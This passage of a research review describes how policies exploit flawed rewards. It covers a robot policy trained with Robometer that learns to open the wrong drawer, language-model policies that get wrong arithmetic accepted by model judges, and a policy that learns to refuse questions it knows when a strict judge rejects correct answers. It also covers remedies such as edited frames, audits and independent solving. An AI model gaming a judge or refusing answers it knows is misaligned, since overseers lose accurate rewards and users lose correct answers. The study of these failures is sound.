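| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

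With Robometer, the success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 14% to 25%. The increase in these failures ranged from 9.2 to 13.5 points across the five Robometer runs, while the change across the five simulator runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three more runs of each kind. Over all eight pairs, wrong-drawer failures rose 8.3 points more with Robometer than with the simulator, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 11.6.

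These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because an attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure only if the task fails. Across all attempts, the share in which the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's reward.

A second experiment shows where the extra failures came from. It used another cabinet layout and a policy that had already trained against both reward models. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Luo and colleagues ran the policy from the same 512 starting conditions before and after training and compared each pair of results. Over five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer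 failures became successes. Training led the policy to open a drawer in attempts that had previously achieved little, but often it opened the wrong one. The increase in wrong-drawer failures therefore came from these attempts rather than from former successes.

### Rewards that end the attempt

RoboReward-8B gave an average reward of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to both successes and wrong-drawer failures. It makes similar errors elsewhere. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg to the pot and left the onion on the table. RoboReward-8B gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

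Robometer's own recipe penalizes the policy for every step until Robometer's success test ends the attempt. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also accepted the wrong drawer sooner, on average at step 236 of 300, versus step 295 for the right one. A policy could therefore avoid about 60 steps of penalties by opening the wrong drawer.

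### A drawer, but not which drawer

Luo and colleagues took 3,584 recorded attempts and scored them again with different instructions. The table shows Robometer's average estimate of success.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
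| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer scored every attempt close to zero when the instruction was about a cup, so it does distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, giving average scores of 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top.

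This is surprising because Robometer trained partly on pairs of videos that show different tasks. In a test by Liang and colleagues, it picked the matching video in 97.6% of such pairs. But two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in much more than the position of a drawer, so a model can get most of these pairs right without learning to tell the top drawer from the middle one. Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

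### Why the accuracy looked good

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks like a good score for a reward model. The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. Since AUROC compares successes and failures in pairs, one can split it by the type of failure:

A = λ × A(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × A(other)

Here λ is the share of failures that are wrong-drawer failures, which is 72 / 424, or 17%. A(wrong drawer) is the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures alone, and it was only 0.539, barely above chance. The AUROC against other failures must then be

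(0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91

Robometer was good at recognising attempts that had achieved little (AUROC 0.91), and these made up 83% of the failures. Even if it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have looked respectable, at about 0.76 (0.83 × 0.91).

Something similar happened with the second layout. Over 20,992 attempts by the starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures. This means it usually scored the wrong drawer above the right one. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-drawer failures.

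### How a KL penalty changes the outcomes

A developer who knows how a reward model scores each kind of outcome can estimate which outcomes training will make more common. The estimate comes from a form of training that includes a KL penalty, which is based on the divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

The sum runs over all possible attempts τ. Training then maximises

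average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers of language models add this penalty. Without it, the best policy produces nothing but the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is accurate and people would want some variety.

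With the penalty, the best policy follows the reweighting rule introduced earlier:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where r(τ) is the reward for an attempt and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in the quantity that training maximises makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

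β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The strength of the optimisation is 1/β. At strength 1, an attempt that scores 1 gains a factor of about 2.7 over one that scores 0.

### The drawer numbers worked through

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. The next table applies the formula at strength 1, with every attempt given the average score for its kind.

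| Outcome | Starting share | Score | e^score | Share × e^score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | 58.5% |

The products add up to 1.408, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. Successes rise from 17.2% to about 23%. Wrong-drawer failures also rise, from 14.1% to about 18%, even though they score slightly lower than successes. The combined share of the other failures falls.

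When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures met this condition, averaging 0.61 against 0.32 for all attempts. Whether successes scored even higher made little difference at first. With the same averages, wrong-drawer failures would keep becoming more common until the optimisation strength reached about 9. They would make up 37% of attempts at strength 10 and still make up 15% at strength 50, where almost no other failures would remain.

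*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. The paper also shows that the size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour. The formula therefore predicts no growth when p is zero.

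### What the averages leave out

Treating every attempt as average ignores the spread of scores within each kind of outcome. That spread matters more as optimisation gets stronger, because under strong optimisation the highest-scoring attempts determine the result. In an invented example, a kind of failure has an average score of 0.1. If every such attempt scores 0.1, then at strength 10 each one gets a multiplier of e¹, or 2.7. If one in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average score is still 0.1, but the average multiplier is about 2,200.

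Luo and colleagues therefore applied the formula to each of the 512 attempts separately. They set the strength so that the average Robometer score rose by as much as it had in training. With that strength, the formula gave a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The measured rises over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Since the strength came from the training results, this tests only whether the formula explains the changes after the fact. The formula gets both directions right but underestimates the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

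One reason for the gap is that the formula only changes how often existing attempts occur, while real training also produces new behaviour. The training method for these runs also kept each update small but didn't penalise the policy's total distance from its starting point, so the formula only approximates it.

Luo and colleagues also tested a restricted policy that fits the formula much better. It could choose only which of 24 fixed sets of random numbers to feed into the diffusion policy, which stayed unchanged. In two of these runs on the drawer task, the policy settled on the choices with the highest Robometer scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53. The falling success rate in these runs would have alerted a developer. With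 the simulator's reward, the same two set-ups ended with 54 and 58 successes.

Across 26 tests of restricted policies on two tasks, the formula's predictions for wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The strength again came from the training results.

### Predictions for stacking cubes

As a stricter test, Luo and colleagues tried to predict the direction of the change before training. They used a second task, in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. The near-miss is to stack a second cube, the decoy, which is either blue or almost the same red.

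The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target cube and half the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually stacked the other one. A wrong stack in this task therefore mainly replaces a right one, so the scores of wrong stacks should be compared with those of right stacks rather than with the average of all attempts.

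With the two red cubes, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was, so the prediction depended on where the target stood. The table shows the three placements that Luo and colleagues tested, with three Robometer runs each. The average for wrong stacks in the last row combines their separate figures for the two decoys.

| Target's position | Decoy | Right stacks, average score | Wrong stacks, average score | Predicted to increase? | Wrong stacks before and after |
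|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

Wrong stacks increased only in the placement where Luo and colleagues had predicted they would. Training on the simulator's reward eliminated wrong stacks there too, so the policy was able to learn the task in that placement. In the other two placements, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. Testing only with the target in the second position would have made Robometer look like a good reward for this task.

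The prediction for the last placement was the most demanding. Choosing the second position earns more reward with the near-red decoy but much less with the blue one, because Robometer gives blue stacks a low score. The policy tends to choose the same position with either decoy, so Luo and colleagues predicted that the average reward across both would determine which position it chose. Applying the formula to each color separately would have predicted a smaller share of right stacks with the near-red decoy, but that share rose by 52 points.

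The prediction also depends on choosing the right comparison. In the second placement, wrong stacks scored 0.52, while all attempts averaged 0.34, so the rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. To choose correctly, the researchers had to know that the starting policy picks cubes by position.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a test that needs no training run:

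1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. On the drawer task these are all attempts, and in stacking they are the right stacks.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts, and for a physical robot a person can label them by watching the videos.

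Its predictions were correct in all nine experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it to full training runs. In five, it predicted that wrong-object failures would grow more than under the simulator's reward, and they did. In the other four, it correctly predicted that they wouldn't. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the experiments cover only two tasks and a few starting policies, so they provide less evidence than nine separate tasks would.

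The check also requires someone to think of the near-miss in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the upper drawer. If a reward model overvalued another kind of failure that nobody had labeled, that failure would be hidden among the rest, as the wrong drawer was in the overall AUROC. The check also can't score a near-miss that the starting policy never produces.

### Putting the other objects back

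If the check rejects a reward model, training less with it doesn't solve the problem. In the runs on the second layout, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Stopping earlier would have reduced these failures, but it would also have reduced successes.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames that Robometer scores. After each attempt, their software uses the simulator's record of the eight frames to render them again, with every object that the instruction doesn't name in its initial position and the robot and the named object as they were. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the edited frames show that drawer in its initial position and the middle drawer still closed, so little in them looks like progress.

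On the drawer task, this lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs with the edited frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own reward. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

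The improvement came from putting the objects back, because rendering the frames a second time without moving anything did not help. In stacking, three runs that only re-rendered the frames ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, and the drawer run also produced many more wrong-drawer failures than before.

A simpler rule made the drawer policy much worse. It gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had also moved another drawer at least that far, so the rule took away the reward for nearly all of them. After training, the policy succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts.

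Comparing scores for two instructions also failed. This method scored each attempt for "open the middle drawer" and subtracted its score for "open the top drawer". With the averages in the earlier table, a success gets 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07, while a wrong-drawer failure gets 0.62 − 0.60 = +0.02. Wrong-drawer failures therefore score higher on average, and the method's AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures was only 0.19.

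Another repair worked but required the simulator to label 384 drawer attempts, which Luo and colleagues used to train a small success classifier. When the classifier was the only reward on the second layout, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying its score by Robometer's raised success by 15.5 points, so Robometer added no measurable benefit to the classifier.

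For language models, Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreeing answers just enough to keep agreement from increasing. A similar penalty for opening the wrong drawer would require software that can detect this failure during training, and detecting it on a real robot is the original problem.

### Trials on a real cabinet

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, which had been trained only in simulation, on a Franka Research 3 robot arm with a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. For each reward, they tested three policies 40 times each. They counted a test as a success if the arm opened the middle drawer by at least 6 cm.

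| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with Robometer on edited frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer training nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's reward has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain. Each of the three Robometer policies had more wrong-drawer failures than any of the other trained policies. The differences in success between the three rewards could easily be due to chance.

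The trials show that a policy that learns to open the wrong drawer in simulation also does so on a real robot. They don't show what would happen if the robot also trained on real footage, but Robometer's scores suggest the same problem would arise. On videos of the untrained policy's 120 real trials, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59 and successes only 0.34. The average score over all trials was 0.10, so Robometer would fail the check here too.

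### Where the repair applies

Making the edited frames requires a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt and move individual objects, which can't be done with an ordinary recording of a real robot. A simulator that tracks objects this closely can often measure success directly, as this one did. On the drawer task, the edited frames gave no better results than that direct measurement. The method is most useful when the simulator tracks the position of every object but nobody has written a reliable test of success.

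Both tasks also use single-task policies, with one to eight full training runs per reward. Luo and colleagues ran physical trials only for the drawer.

The repair works only if the mistake involves an object that the instruction doesn't name. It would not have helped with the toy monkey that a gripper held above the towel, because the instruction names both objects. The software would leave them where they were, and the reward model would score the same misleading picture.

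## Arithmetic solutions accepted by a language-model judge

In Wang's arithmetic experiments, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted a solution whose only error was in its last sum, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The judge was almost five times as large as the policy that generated the solution.

An answer key can show whether an answer in school arithmetic is correct, just as the simulator could show which drawer the robot had opened in the drawer experiments. Wang used the key to measure accuracy but withheld it from the judge, which therefore had to work as it would on tasks that have no key. Accuracy depended only on the final number, unlike in the grading of full proofs.

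### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B), first trained to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. They solved 33% and 61%, respectively, of 200 problems kept out of training. Wang paired them with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families in 12 combinations, and ran each two to four times.

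The judge read a problem and a solution, and had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was

σ(aG + b)

where G is the judge's log-odds for "Yes" minus its log-odds for "No", and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Wang chose a and b for each judge by comparing its scores with the answer key on solutions from before training, so at that stage a reward of 0.82 meant roughly an 82% chance of being correct. Each training step used eight solutions to each of eight problems. There was no KL penalty.

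To compare judges, Wang set a cut-off for each combination so that the judge initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct solutions. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong solutions above that cut-off. Some judges accept many wrong solutions from the start, so Wang defines a "fooled fraction" that measures only the increase:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the rate before training. The value of h is 0 if the rate doesn't change and 1 if the judge comes to accept every wrong solution. For the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, the rate rose from 26.5% to about 86% in steps 101–150, so h was about 0.81 (0.595 / 0.735).

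### More acceptance without more accuracy

The same judge accepted 57% of the policy's solutions to the held-out problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. So at least 24% of the solutions were wrong but accepted before training, and at least 66% were after 150 steps.

The next table shows the results for the 0.5B policy with seven judges. The fooled fraction is the average over steps 101–150.

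| Judge | AUROC before training | Solutions accepted | Accuracy (33% before) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
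| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Similarly, the 1.5B policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 43% with the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and stayed at 61% with the largest. No combination improved accuracy by more than 4 points on average at any check during training.

Accuracy might have stayed flat because of the judge's rewards or because the policy was unable to learn more, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, and the interval included zero, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judge. The large falls in accuracy can be attributed to the judge, because accuracy did not collapse when the reward came from the answer key.

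In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy on the training problems rose early in training, which a developer might have taken as a sign that the policy was learning. During training, the policy picks its words partly at random, which leads to mistakes it would avoid by always choosing the likeliest word. Training made these random choices rarer. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy had risen by 13 points when it sampled at random, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the likeliest word.

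### Mostly wrong plans

The mistaken sum is easy to follow but is not a typical error. Wang classified the first error in each of 220 accepted solutions that the software had marked wrong. In 127 of them the plan was wrong, for example because it left out a step or used the wrong operation. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. Weaker judges did not accept noticeably more arithmetic slips than stronger judges did.

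The accepted solutions were fluent and confident. In nearly every combination, the wrong solutions that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so it was not accepting them because they were long.

In a separate check of 300 solutions marked wrong, 17 were correct but the software had misread the answer, usually because another number followed it. Twelve of these came from the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge. Correcting for such errors lowers that combination's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37 and barely changes the others.

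### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

A judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging or because it is more capable than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) emphasise the second explanation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

Their experiments at Google DeepMind used competition-style mathematics and much larger models than Wang's. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems itself. The policy, a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. As training continued, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell from its peak. The policy exploited an even weaker judge sooner. But weakening a judge reduces both its quality and its lead over the policy, so this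 result can't show which of the two matters.

Wang tried to separate them by comparing combinations. One measure of the judge's lead is

logit(judge's AUROC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge had a lead of 1.49 over the 1.5B policy. If the lead determined how long a judge held out, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. A second pair of combinations also contradicted the idea that a larger lead protects the judge for longer.

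The fooled fraction was more strongly correlated with the judge's quality than with the lead. Across the 12 combinations, its rank correlation with the judge's AUROC before training was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the lead was −0.30, and the interval included zero. Within each model family, the larger judge was also harder to fool.

Twelve combinations are still too few to show that quality matters more than the lead, because the difference between the two correlations could be zero. AUROC also leaves much unexplained. The 7B OLMo judge and the 8B Llama judge had nearly the same AUROC, but their fooled fractions were 0.85 and 0.67. Wang's experiments don't test a clearly weaker judge, because the only judge smaller than its policy could solve almost as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). They also don't test larger policies or judges that reason before giving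 a verdict.

The link with AUROC may not apply to judges trained specifically for grading. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to compare mathematical answers with a reference. On a fixed set of difficult cases, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. But a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned model and not the original.

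Lyu and colleagues' rule predicts which judge error a policy will exploit first. They observed exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted wrong answer is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. The rule doesn't predict which errors the policy will exploit later, because an error that the judge accepts more often can replace the first one.

### Making the judge solve the problem first

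Adding more judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its GSM8K answers. Zhou limited the model's written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass.

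Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false-positive rate at 72%. But when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, so Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer had biased its calculation.

A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, about 7% here. When Zhou used independent solving as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the checks, although the policy didn't become more accurate. The method needs a final answer that software can compare and a judge that can solve the problem. On programming problems, independent solving made a weak 1.7B judge worse.

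Kenton and colleagues gave the judge a critic. Their policy wrote solutions in some attempts and criticised them in others. If the judge gave a solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so it gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the answer key as reward, and it held up much better as training continued. The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it persuaded the judge on almost every problem, so the researchers limited them to 150 words.

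### What the reward leaves out

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theory of these failures. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In their version, a verifier gives each answer 1 or 0, and it may be a judge or, for example, an incomplete set of program tests. The theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and it uses two quantities:

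- p, the acceptance probability, is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.
- q, the wrong share, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q), and the share that are wrong but accepted is pq. Every accepted answer earns 1, so the average reward is

p(1 − q) + pq = p

For a given p, the reward does not depend on what share of the accepted answers are wrong, so a policy whose accepted answers are all correct gets the same reward as one whose accepted answers are all wrong.

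Wang's figures for the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge show how different the two quantities can be. As p rose from 0.57 to 0.91, q rose from at least 0.42 to at least 0.73. The q values are minimums because the real judge also rejected some correct solutions.

If p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change, the share of correct answers changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′

Accepting more answers brings a gain, but also a loss as wrong answers make up a larger share of those accepted. Accuracy falls when the loss exceeds the gain.

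Equal rewards might be expected to leave the wrong share unchanged. That is true of the reweighting formula used for the drawer experiments, which multiplies equally rewarded answers to the same question by the same factor. Moya and colleagues instead study gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. They find that q grows when

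(s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_W − s_C‖² > 0

C stands for correct answers, W for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and R for rejected answers. Each s is the direction of parameter change that raises its group's log-probability fastest. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves.

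In the simplest example, one question has three possible answers, one of each kind. The logarithm of the ratio W / C changes at the rate

(1 − p)(W − C)

where W and C are now the probabilities of the two accepted answers. Whichever is more common pulls further ahead. Suppose the shares are 20% correct, 30% wrong but accepted, and 50% rejected. Both accepted answers become more common, but the wrong one gains on the correct one. At 30%, 60% and 10%, the correct answer is already becoming less common, although the verifier still gives it full reward.

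### Why checking some answers can help

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect these errors from training records alone. The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one case and some wrong answers in another, yet the questions, answers, rewards and updates would look the same in both.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones. A method that uses only these records can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers, because an adjustment that helps in one case could do harm if the correct and wrong labels were swapped. Outside knowledge can remove this limit. For example, 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41, so the accepted total of 31 is wrong.

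The remedy in the paper relies on audits, which are reliable checks of some accepted answers. It adds the following correction to each parameter update:

−λP∇p_A

Moving along the gradient ∇p_A would produce more of the wrong answers found by the audits, so the minus sign makes the policy produce fewer. P removes the part of this correction that would change how fast overall acceptance is growing. Any probability taken from accepted wrong answers then goes to correct ones. λ sets the strength of the correction, which must be enough to overcome the verifier's push towards errors. The audited errors also have to be similar enough to the unaudited ones for the correction to reduce both.

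In one test, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, though only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The flaw in this task was simple and the audits were always right, so less obvious errors may be harder to correct.

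### Correct answers that a judge rejects

Moya and colleagues' assumption leaves out false negatives, which earlier evidence suggested do less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives mostly delayed training. When their verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the policy stopped using that format and then reached nearly its usual accuracy. Gupta and Joshi note that, in another run, the policy switched to Chinese when the verifier rejected English.

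In Yue and Vance's experiments, the policy could not get around rejection in this way. It answered short factual questions and received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a lenient judge, the policy learned to answer almost every question, including those it got wrong. Yue and Vance therefore made the judge stricter, until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At this setting, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it assigned that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

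This caused the previously described refusals to name capitals of former states. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a strict judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on twelve correct answers about such capitals. Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 31% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it gave the right capital in about 95% of these cases when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

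This is evidence that false negatives matter as well as false positives. A policy can change the format of an answer and still be correct, but a question about a country's capital has only one correct answer. When the judge rejects that answer, the policy earns more by saying "I don't know" than by answering correctly.

By contrast, wrongly rewarded answers mostly affected the questions the policy had trained on. This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that policies produced more accepted errors on new problems. The difference may be because a fluent but mistaken method can be reused on new problems, whereas a wrong fact usually fits only one question. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer also carries over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

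Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not show the loss of correct answers about the capitals of former states. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges rejected similar answers. Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections of reliable answers by question type before training, and counting refusals by question type afterwards.

They also tested a reward that needs no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this worked almost as well as the real answer key, and the policies refused to answer for only 9–11% of the former-state capitals they had known. It worked less well when a policy often agreed with itself on wrong answers, so choosing the cut-off still requires some questions with known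 answers.

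## Proofs that are almost right

In the arithmetic experiments, a grader could use an answer key to tell whether a solution was correct. Many problems in higher mathematics ask for a proof instead of a number. The argument itself is the answer to these problems, so a grader has to check every step.

One bad step can make a proof worthless. A well-known example "proves" that 2 = 1. Let a and b be equal and not zero. Then

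a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

a + b = b

Since a equals b, the last line means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. The only mistake is in the last line, which divides both sides by a − b, and a − b is 0. The earlier lines are all correct, but they don't support the conclusion.

### Marks for an unfinished proof

An examiner has a different purpose, which is to find out how much mathematics a student knows. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The student has to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme awards 7 points:

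- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have roots that are all real and all different

If the proof of the last fact is flawed, the score can't exceed 5. That is a fair mark for a student who found most of the argument but didn't prove the theorem.

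Used as a training reward, the same scheme can favor the wrong policy, as RoboReward's five-point scale could. A policy that always writes a proof with this flaw averages 5 points. A policy that scores either 7 or 0 has to complete more than 71% of its proofs to average more. Ma and colleagues tested three models from 2025, and the strongest scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems. If the second policy went from completing 30% of its proofs to completing 60%, it would average 4.2 points, which is still less than the first policy's 5.

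Giving no reward for incomplete proofs also causes problems. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, point out that a proof that fails at its last step then gets the same reward as a hopeless one, so a policy learns nothing from problems it can almost solve. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, similarly warn that a reward model trained only on right and wrong would ignore the partial understanding in "near-miss" proofs, their term for plausible arguments with a subtle but fatal gap. They don't test this, and their own scale shows the opposite danger, because such proofs often score 0.75 out of 1.

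### A judge that supplies the missing rule

Partial marks are a deliberate choice, but a grader can also give full marks because it overlooks a gap. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built 900 logic puzzles that show how this happens. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, and a model has to derive a conclusion and name the facts and rules it uses at each step. In one puzzle, the model QwQ-32B wrote a step that, in the paper's short labels, amounts to this:

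- Operational (from step 1)
- Dispensers (fact 2)
- Therefore, Controlled

Under rule 5 of the puzzle, if Operational and Dispensers both hold, then Controlled holds. But the model didn't cite rule 5, and its conclusion doesn't follow without it. The two premises it cited could both be true while the conclusion is false, which adding rule 5 would make impossible.

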